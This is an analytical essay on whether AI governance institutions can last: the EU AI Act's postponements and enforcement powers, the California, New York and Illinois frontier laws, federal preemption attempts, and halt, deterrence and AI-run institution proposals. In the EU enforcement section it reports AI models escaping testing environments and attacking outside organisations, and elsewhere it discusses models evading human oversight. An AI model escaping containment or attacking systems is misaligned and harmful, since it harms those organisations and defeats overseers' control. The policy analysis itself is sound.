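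The members ran joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models, partly to see whether they got the same results. The exercises revealed practical problems, such as how much results changed with the language of the test. An AI treaty would need this knowledge, because governments that measure danger differently will disagree about whether anyone has broken its limits.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, and the United States remained a member. As the two national bodies had done, the network dropped "safety" from its name and continued its technical work. The new name is more accurate, since the network has never had the power to inspect companies or limit what they build.

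This may help it last, because technical organisations have outlived security ones and a network that compares testing methods gives governments little reason to leave. But it has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so it would not appear in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of international organisations. A government could stop taking part without notice by sending nobody to the next meeting.

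Burnham plans to pursue international cooperation mainly through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and will be chaired by Britain in 2027. He wants a "Manchester Compact" under which people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts check how developers manage the danger. The British institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and he has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He did not mention the network in his announcement. Unlike the network, the compact would include China, but it would need the agreement of governments that have so far not committed to letting anyone test their companies' models.

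## AI laws in the European Union and the American states

The American and British testing bodies rest on decisions that a president or minister can reverse alone. Changing a statute usually takes a majority of legislators, so statutes should be harder to undo. Among the American agencies that Lewis studied, those based on statutes lasted longer. The AI laws of the European Union and the American states are too new for a similar comparison, but politicians have already tried to weaken many of them, and some attempts have succeeded.

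### How the EU postponed part of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of human control. Legislators scheduled the rules to take effect over three years, and in 2026 they changed some of the dates.

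| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

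The EU made these changes through ordinary legislation. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a text in May 2026. Both had formally approved it by 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply.

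The main official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the law, and without them it has to guess what an inspector will accept. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Although the standards bodies had no authority to change the law, their lateness gave legislators a good reason to change it.

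Many politicians also wanted lighter rules. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left accused the EU of yielding to blackmail, while four other groups, from the liberals to the far right, thought the amendments did not go far enough. The Act could therefore face another round of cuts before December 2027. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

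Some duties did become weaker. The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, but it now mainly directs the Commission and member states to help companies with this. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some AI features in products from the high-risk category. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own safety law.

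Legislators refused some of the Commission's proposed cuts. They kept the rule that a company must register its system in an EU database even if it decides the system is exempt from the high-risk rules. They also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The process took about seven months and happened largely in public, whereas President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in a day.

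The postponed duties mostly concern discrimination, product safety and similar harms. The delay did not change the dates for the rules aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it is little evidence of how well those rules would hold up.

### The Commission's powers over frontier developers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to make a company give it access to a model. Neither the American nor the British testing body can do this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, restrict the model in the EU or withdraw it from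 the market.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding before closing the case. This could bring improvements sooner than a long dispute over a fine, if the commitments are specific enough to check.

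The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments also increased the office's workload by having it supervise most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

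### An early test of enforcement

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the EU's AI Office asked both companies for more information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews.

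On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, a developer could lose control of a dangerous model before release without breaking the main European law on such models. Legislators could amend the Act to cover these cases, but they would have to reopen it while several party groups want to cut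 it further.

A formal investigation might also take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Its main duties took effect in August 2023, and the Commission began proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. But it did not impose its first fine under the law, €120 million on X, until December 2025. A similar delay would not matter much if AI companies changed their behaviour as soon as an investigation opened, as Christoph thinks some platforms did. Companies that waited for the outcome could release several generations of models first.

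Both companies are American, so Washington could retaliate if the Commission fined them. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in 2026 under another EU law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission could respond to such threats by settling for weak commitments or never opening a case. Either response would leave the law unchanged, but developers would know they had little to fear from it.

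### Three state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on large frontier developers. California and New York count a developer as large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Its duties include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers, reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days |
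| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework, reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Under the EU's law, a company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €600 million, so the American fines are unlikely to deter a large company by themselves. Bad publicity might do more, since reporters and lawyers can quote a company's published framework against it if the company ignores it.

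Legislators had wanted stricter laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, to hire independent auditors and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of SB 53, the narrower bill that replaced it, required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

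New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and reduce the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois, by contrast, passed a law that is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

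The bargaining before these laws passed probably weakened them more than anything that has happened since. The requirements left in California and New York are mostly for disclosure, which costs a large company little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about undemanding treaties also applies here, because a law that requires companies to publish what they already do can last a long time without restraining them.

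Colorado's law was more demanding, but the state replaced it before its duties applied to anyone. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems, and postponed its start from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI and the federal Justice Department then challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

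### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on most commercial matters. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republicans tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

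Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's.

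EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Lawsuits and the threat of losing money can still put pressure on a state, particularly a small one. Even so, six months after Trump's executive order, most states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

A more serious attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bill on the American testing centre, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier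 laws of California, New York and Illinois and to leave state attorneys general the power to enforce the federal version.

The draft would have reduced the states' power without necessarily weakening the rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how they handled catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to cover risks from models they used only internally, including models that might get around human oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day, far more than under state laws.

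Opponents were more worried that states could no longer add requirements. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum. Three years is a long time to stop states from adding requirements, because they learn from each other's laws. New York's legislators reworked their law to be more like California's before the governor signed it, and Illinois then added audits.

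Obernolte and Trahan have since proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state frontier laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the federal rules be only a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. That would remove most of the threat to the stricter states, although someone would have to decide which laws counted as more protective.

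The November elections gave the Democrats control of the House from January 2027, which makes a broad federal override of state AI laws less likely. Strict federal rules are not much closer, though, because, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, they would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. No federal statute currently overrides the state frontier laws, but a compromise in the next Congress could change that.

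### How a law weakens without repeal

Repealing a law attracts attention and forces legislators to defend their decision. Postponing a duty is easier because everyone can say they still support it. A delay also makes another delay more likely. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money that their less diligent competitors saved, so more companies may wait next time, and legislators will then hear that the industry isn't ready.

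Changes to definitions are harder for outsiders to notice. Few voters will read the EU's definition of a safety component, but manufacturers know which of their products it covers. The same imbalance will affect any future argument over what counts as a frontier model.

A legal definition can also become weaker without being amended. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Both use computation as a proxy for dangerous abilities, which are harder to measure. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2031, which is below both thresholds.

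The Commission can revise its threshold without a new law and can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. California's revenue test also leaves a gap, because a company could build a dangerous model before it earned $500 million a year. Legislators chose such tests partly to spare small companies, which made sense while only rich companies could afford to train the most capable models.

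Lawmakers can also leave a regulator's powers intact but give it too little money to use them. The EU could decline to fund the AI Office's 38 extra posts without amending the AI Act, and a count of laws in force would show no change. The lack of inspectors might become obvious only after an accident, as it did at Boeing.

### What helps a law last

Courts protect laws from officials who want to ignore them. Trump's task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid, whereas a president could weaken the American testing centre without persuading anyone. But courts can also strike down a law or weaken it. A company might persuade a judge that a duty to publish safety information violates its freedom of speech, or that the EU's research exemption covers everything a developer does before release. The outcome depends on the particular law and judge. Colorado's legislators changed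 their law before a court had ruled on it.

Companies that have already paid to comply with a law may come to support it, as chemical companies did with the Montreal Protocol. Most of the large frontier developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta has not signed, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has set up teams to follow the code loses little if the rules stay, and it might lose an advantage if a rival could ignore them.

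Industry support for regulation is probably weaker for AI than it was for refrigerants. Chemical companies that had built factories to make substitutes needed customers to keep buying the substitutes, whereas an AI developer can save money by dropping its safety framework at any time. Large developers also have a reason to prefer one federal law to several state laws, so some of the companies with the most compliance experience may lobby for a federal law that overrides the state ones.

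Having AI laws in several jurisdictions makes it more likely that at least one survives, because a company that wants to escape them all has to defeat each one. If California, New York and Illinois each had a 4% chance a year of losing its frontier law, about the rate at which the agencies Lewis studied ended, each law would have a 34% chance of disappearing within ten years. If the risks were independent, the chance that all three disappeared in that time would be about 4%.

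The three state laws aren't independent, because Congress could override them all at once. If there were also a 3% chance each year of a complete federal override, the chance of losing all three laws within ten years would rise from 4% to about 29%. Nearly all of that risk would come from the federal override, so a fourth or fifth state law would hardly reduce it.

The EU's AI Act adds more protection than another state law would, since Congress cannot override it and most frontier developers want to sell in Europe. The US government can still threaten tariffs, and a developer could keep its most dangerous models out of the European market. It is much less certain that the Act would apply to a model that a company used only inside its American offices, and the three state laws would matter most in that case.

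## Proposals for AI institutions meant to last for decades or longer

Politicians designed today's AI laws and testing bodies mainly for the models of the next few years. A safety declaration may depend on arrangements that work for much longer, and a few researchers have explored what those could be. Some would rely on a treaty backed by force. Others expect governments' fear of each other to be the main safeguard, and others ask whether AI itself could keep an institution going.

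### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is the most detailed treaty proposal and includes a full draft text. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

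The draft limits how many computing operations developers may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training with 10²² to 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training with fewer would be unrestricted. This ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

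To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

Nuclear inspectors who audited only declared sites missed secret ones, and the draft is meant to avoid this. A member could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

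But a challenge inspection would need a consensus of the Executive Council, and the inspected country would have to approve the inspectors. If consensus means that every council member must agree, China and the United States could each block inspections at home. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China each run their own checks using their intelligence agencies, so catching violations by the two most important members would depend heavily on spying.

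### Withdrawal and defection

The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice under the usual "supreme interests" clause, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

The terms might work for a small country that imports its chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to give up the chips it needed, and probably only force could make it. Scher and colleagues admit the difficulty and point to North Korea, which kept building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or that new chips could stop working unless several countries kept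 approving them. These measures would make the exit terms much easier to enforce, but each government would have to trust that its rival couldn't use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Except in an emergency, other members would try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking stronger action. As a last resort, any of them could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the rest would promise not to retaliate. The same would apply to countries that had left or never joined.

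These threats are believable against a weak country, but making them against the United States or China means threatening a nuclear power, and each new generation of leaders would have to be willing to do it. Those leaders might also have very little time to act, because the treaty leaves AI chips in use and a country that decided to break it could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose many of the AI services they already use.

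### Why a fixed limit weakens

A fixed limit on computing power would lose its effect over time even if every member complied. The same would happen to the thresholds in the EU's and California's laws if nobody updated them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that a developer could train it without telling anyone. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to one in about two and a half years to stay equally effective. Eventually home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

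The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. The table shows how long the original thresholds would remain useful, depending on how much the ban slowed progress.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until a 10²⁴ model needs only 10²² | Total fall over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold (the historical estimate) | 4 | 3.5 billion-fold |
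| 1.5-fold | 11 | 3,300-fold |
| 1.2-fold | 25 | 38-fold |

To last for decades with these thresholds, a halt would need to prevent about five-sixths of the usual progress, roughly as in the bottom row. That would be hard to achieve with a research ban, since ideas are harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues would have officials interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor, but a few people with ordinary computers could still make an important discovery. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

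The plan also assumes that the halt begins before AI can do much of this research itself. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once AI could do so, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. A halt that started now might therefore need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

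Erosion also helps any government that wants a weaker treaty. The draft lets a technical body revise the thresholds, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust its timetable, but the Executive Council can veto the changes. Each revision would bring more people under the rules, starting with small companies and universities. A reluctant government could object to each one as too burdensome, without withdrawing from the treaty or breaking any rule. Within a few years, the unrevised limits would permit what they had once forbidden.

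### When a halt should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight earlier agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set out criteria for deciding when it was no longer needed. Scher and colleagues suggest some criteria for AI, such as a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, but leave the details open.

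Finke would start with a five-year agreement to limit the computing power used in training. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Finke argues that members should have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

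Governments would probably find a treaty with a fixed time limit easier to sign than an unlimited one, but, like New START, it would lapse if they could not agree to continue it. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limit to run out could spend the intervening years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could organise around the approaching date. The draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, continues by default. Because major changes need a consensus of the council, a government that benefited from the halt could keep it in force after the danger had passed.

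### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival governments can restrain each other without long treaty negotiations. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a government has a strong reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project if it expects the rival either to lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or to keep control and perhaps become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Sabotage is also fairly easy. Spies can tamper with training data, hackers can attack a data centre's cooling, and a missile can destroy the building.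 Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long. A government that understands this should expect its rivals to disable any attempt to build superintelligence, and so should not make one.

This approach has advantages as a substitute for institutions, because it has no expiry date and no secretariat for a hostile government to defund. Intelligence agencies do much of the work, and governments fund them whatever they think of AI. Even a president who disliked every UN body would want intelligence on what China was building.

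Deterrence still takes a good deal of work to maintain, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Rivals have to know which projects would provoke an attack and how the attacks would escalate. They need enough access to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service, and they have to keep AI chips away from governments that deterrence might not restrain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this work to the ABM Treaty, which lasted only until one US president decided to withdraw.

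Sabotaging AI projects would require better surveillance than nuclear deterrence does. A country can deter a nuclear attack by promising to retaliate afterwards, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. A government that learns about the project too late may have no useful response. Barnett and Scher, two of the MIRI researchers behind the halt proposal, point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and interfere with them.

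Developers are trying to strengthen their security. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its models better (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Better protection against theft is sensible, but it may also make a project harder for a rival government to monitor. As the computation needed for a dangerous system falls, developers could also build one in smaller data centres, which are harder to find.

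Leaders would also have to be willing to act. AI improves gradually, so each new model might look like too small a step to justify attacking a nuclear power. Even Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, is a discouraging precedent. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy many of its centrifuges in about 2010, but Iran later enriched far more uranium.

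Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". They expect governments to adopt more transparency and verification over time, which would require inspectors again. Deterrence avoids some of the ways treaties end, but it depends on surveillance that never lapses and a long succession of leaders willing to act on it.

The two plans are more alike than they first appear. Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification toothless, but the MIRI draft includes verification and a threat of force. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual threats of sabotage and low under a halt. Their rating for the halt seems too low, at least if its members might have to bomb data centres to enforce it.

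### Limits that companies adopt themselves

OpenAI's leaders have suggested limits that would depend on companies agreeing to them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training.

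Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A cap on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into that stage. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, navies competed in building large cruisers.

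In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how quickly a perplexity cap might erode, using models that anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best of these models overall, so a cap might at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a cap forced those companies to concentrate on other methods.

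Under the plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually, so none could compel another to keep to them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) thinks this amounts to no limits at all. This is a little harsh, because the companies have accepted some disadvantages. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where it stands. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

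Sacrifices of a few weeks are weak evidence that companies would hold back for decades. A new competitor or a bad year could end the arrangement without a vote in any legislature. The limits might be more useful as a trial of rules that governments could later make compulsory.

### Institutions maintained by AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether AI could carry out an institution's goals for far longer than people can. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their claim is about what would then be possible, and they say little about how likely it is. The argument has four steps:

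1. **Preserving the goals.** A written charter leaves gaps, and the people who could explain it die. An institution could instead store AI minds that understood what its founders meant and could judge new situations. Error correction would keep the copies accurate, and storing them in many places would protect them from local accidents.
2. **Carrying the goals out.** Human officials also want status, money or an easier life. Designers could build AI staff to care only about the institution's purpose, test them in many simulated emergencies and perhaps inspect their reasoning directly.
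3. **Preventing drift.** AI staff might change as they learned from experience. For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy with the original values, brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the answer. It could also reset ordinary staff often and settle disagreements by majority vote.
4. **Surviving attack.** An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could spread backups across the planet and produce enough loyal AI systems to outnumber any opponents. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building rival powers or weapons of mass destruction.

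"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-based institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. One goal the paper gives as an example is enforcing a ban on certain weapons, and a ban on dangerous AI would presumably work the same way.

The first three steps address problems that have damaged real institutions, such as the loss of expertise at the FAA. An AI inspector could keep its skills indefinitely and would not leave for a job in industry.

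However, voting does not correct errors that all the copies share. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If a flaw inherited from training made all 11 misjudge the same 10% of cases, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time. This is another common-cause failure, and adding copies would not fix it. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting removes random drift, and they rely on testing and inspection to find systematic errors.

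The last step has the least historical precedent. Wars and quarrels between great powers have ended many institutions, but the argument assumes that this one already dominates the world and is therefore safe from them. A smaller AI-run inspectorate would lack that protection against a president who wanted to switch it off.

### Alignment, permanence and consent

The plan needs reliably aligned AI, which people lack during the acute risk period. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that humanity currently knows less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people, but they suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. If they are right, an AI-run institution could help once the problem is solved, for instance by stopping reckless developers from building unsafe systems, but it could not safely replace human institutions before then. OpenAI also worries that people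 might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

Permanence is dangerous even if the alignment works. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could itself be an existential catastrophe. A dictator could use one to keep power forever, and well-meaning founders could choose the wrong values by mistake. The members of the Montreal Protocol encouraged the switch to HFCs, but later had to restrict HFCs because they warm the climate. An institution unable to revise its goals might have kept protecting the ozone layer while ignoring the warming.

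The founders could let people amend those goals. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Allowing amendments would be much safer, but it would bring back some of the political risk that AI was meant to remove. One election might end the ban on dangerous AI if a simple majority could amend it, while requiring near-unanimity could let a few beneficiaries keep a harmful rule in place for centuries.

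A halt run by humans has a milder version of this problem, because governments could misuse its power to track chips and monitor researchers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that a halt would lock in a bad outcome as moderate. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which they consider a greater danger. That may well be true, but the danger of concentrated power is a reason to limit the halt's powers carefully as well as a reason to have a halt.

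Powerful governments would also have to agree to be bound, and very little in the history of treaties suggests that they would. Washington and Moscow kept the right to withdraw even from the agreements that protected them from each other's missiles, and the MIRI draft also includes a right to withdraw. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could not later change. A single government or company that already had overwhelming power would need much less agreement from others, so the easiest way to create such an institution is also one of the most dangerous.

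A more modest use of AI would avoid some of these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, so no human inspector would learn the developer's secrets. These inspectors might make governments more willing to accept inspections, and people could still correct or replace them. Rival governments would first have to agree on who would build them and how to check them for tampering, and any government could still refuse to admit them.

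## From the historical record to a probability

A safety declaration needs more than a hazard rate estimated from older institutions, because the risk of catastrophe also depends on how dangerous the world becomes after the institution ends and how soon somebody replaces it.

### A worked example

Lewis's model includes 251 terminations of American agencies in 6,477 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), which gives a hazard rate of about 3.9% a year. If that rate were constant, the chance that an agency still existed after *t* years would be e^(−0.039*t*), or 46% after twenty years.

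Suppose the agency is an AI inspectorate, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% a year while the inspectorate works and 1% a year after it fails. Both figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

There are two ways to get through 50 years without a catastrophe. The inspectorate might last the whole time, or it might fail at some point and the world might be lucky for the years that remain. Let *h* be the hazard rate, *a* the yearly risk while the inspectorate works, *b* the yearly risk afterwards and *T* the number of years. Adding the two possibilities gives the chance of no catastrophe:

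e^(−(*a*+*h*)*T*) + *h* e^(−*bT*) × [1 − e^(−(*a*+*h*−*b*)*T*)] / (*a*+*h*−*b*)

With the numbers above, this comes to 0.143 + 0.622 = 0.765, so the chance of catastrophe is about 23.5%.

Adding up the risk from each year gives a rougher estimate. On average, the inspectorate works for about 22 of the 50 years. The other 28 years, at 1% each, contribute 28%, and the 22 protected years contribute only 0.2%. The total is a little too high because it counts catastrophes after the first one, but nearly all the risk comes from the years without an inspectorate.

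The table repeats the calculation for other hazard rates and for inspectorates that somebody replaces.

| Hazard rate per year | Average time until a replacement works | Average years without an inspectorate, out of 50 | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9% | Never replaced | 27.9 | 23.5% |
| 3.9% | 7 years | 9.5 | 9% |
| 3.9% | 2 years | 3.5 | 3.8% |
| 0.2% | Never replaced | 2.4 | 2.5% |
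| 0.2% | 2 years | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0% | Not needed | 0 | 0.5% |

Replacing a failed inspectorate within two years cuts the risk from 23.5% to 3.8%. To do as well without replacement, the inspectorate would need an annual hazard rate of about 0.33%, which means an average life of 300 years instead of 26. Nobody knows how to design an institution that lasts 300 years. It is much easier to prepare for a quick replacement by drafting a successor's statute in advance, keeping a list of qualified inspectors and storing copies of the records elsewhere.

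In many of Lewis's 251 terminations, another agency took over the work, so the rows with a replacement may describe those cases better than the first row does.

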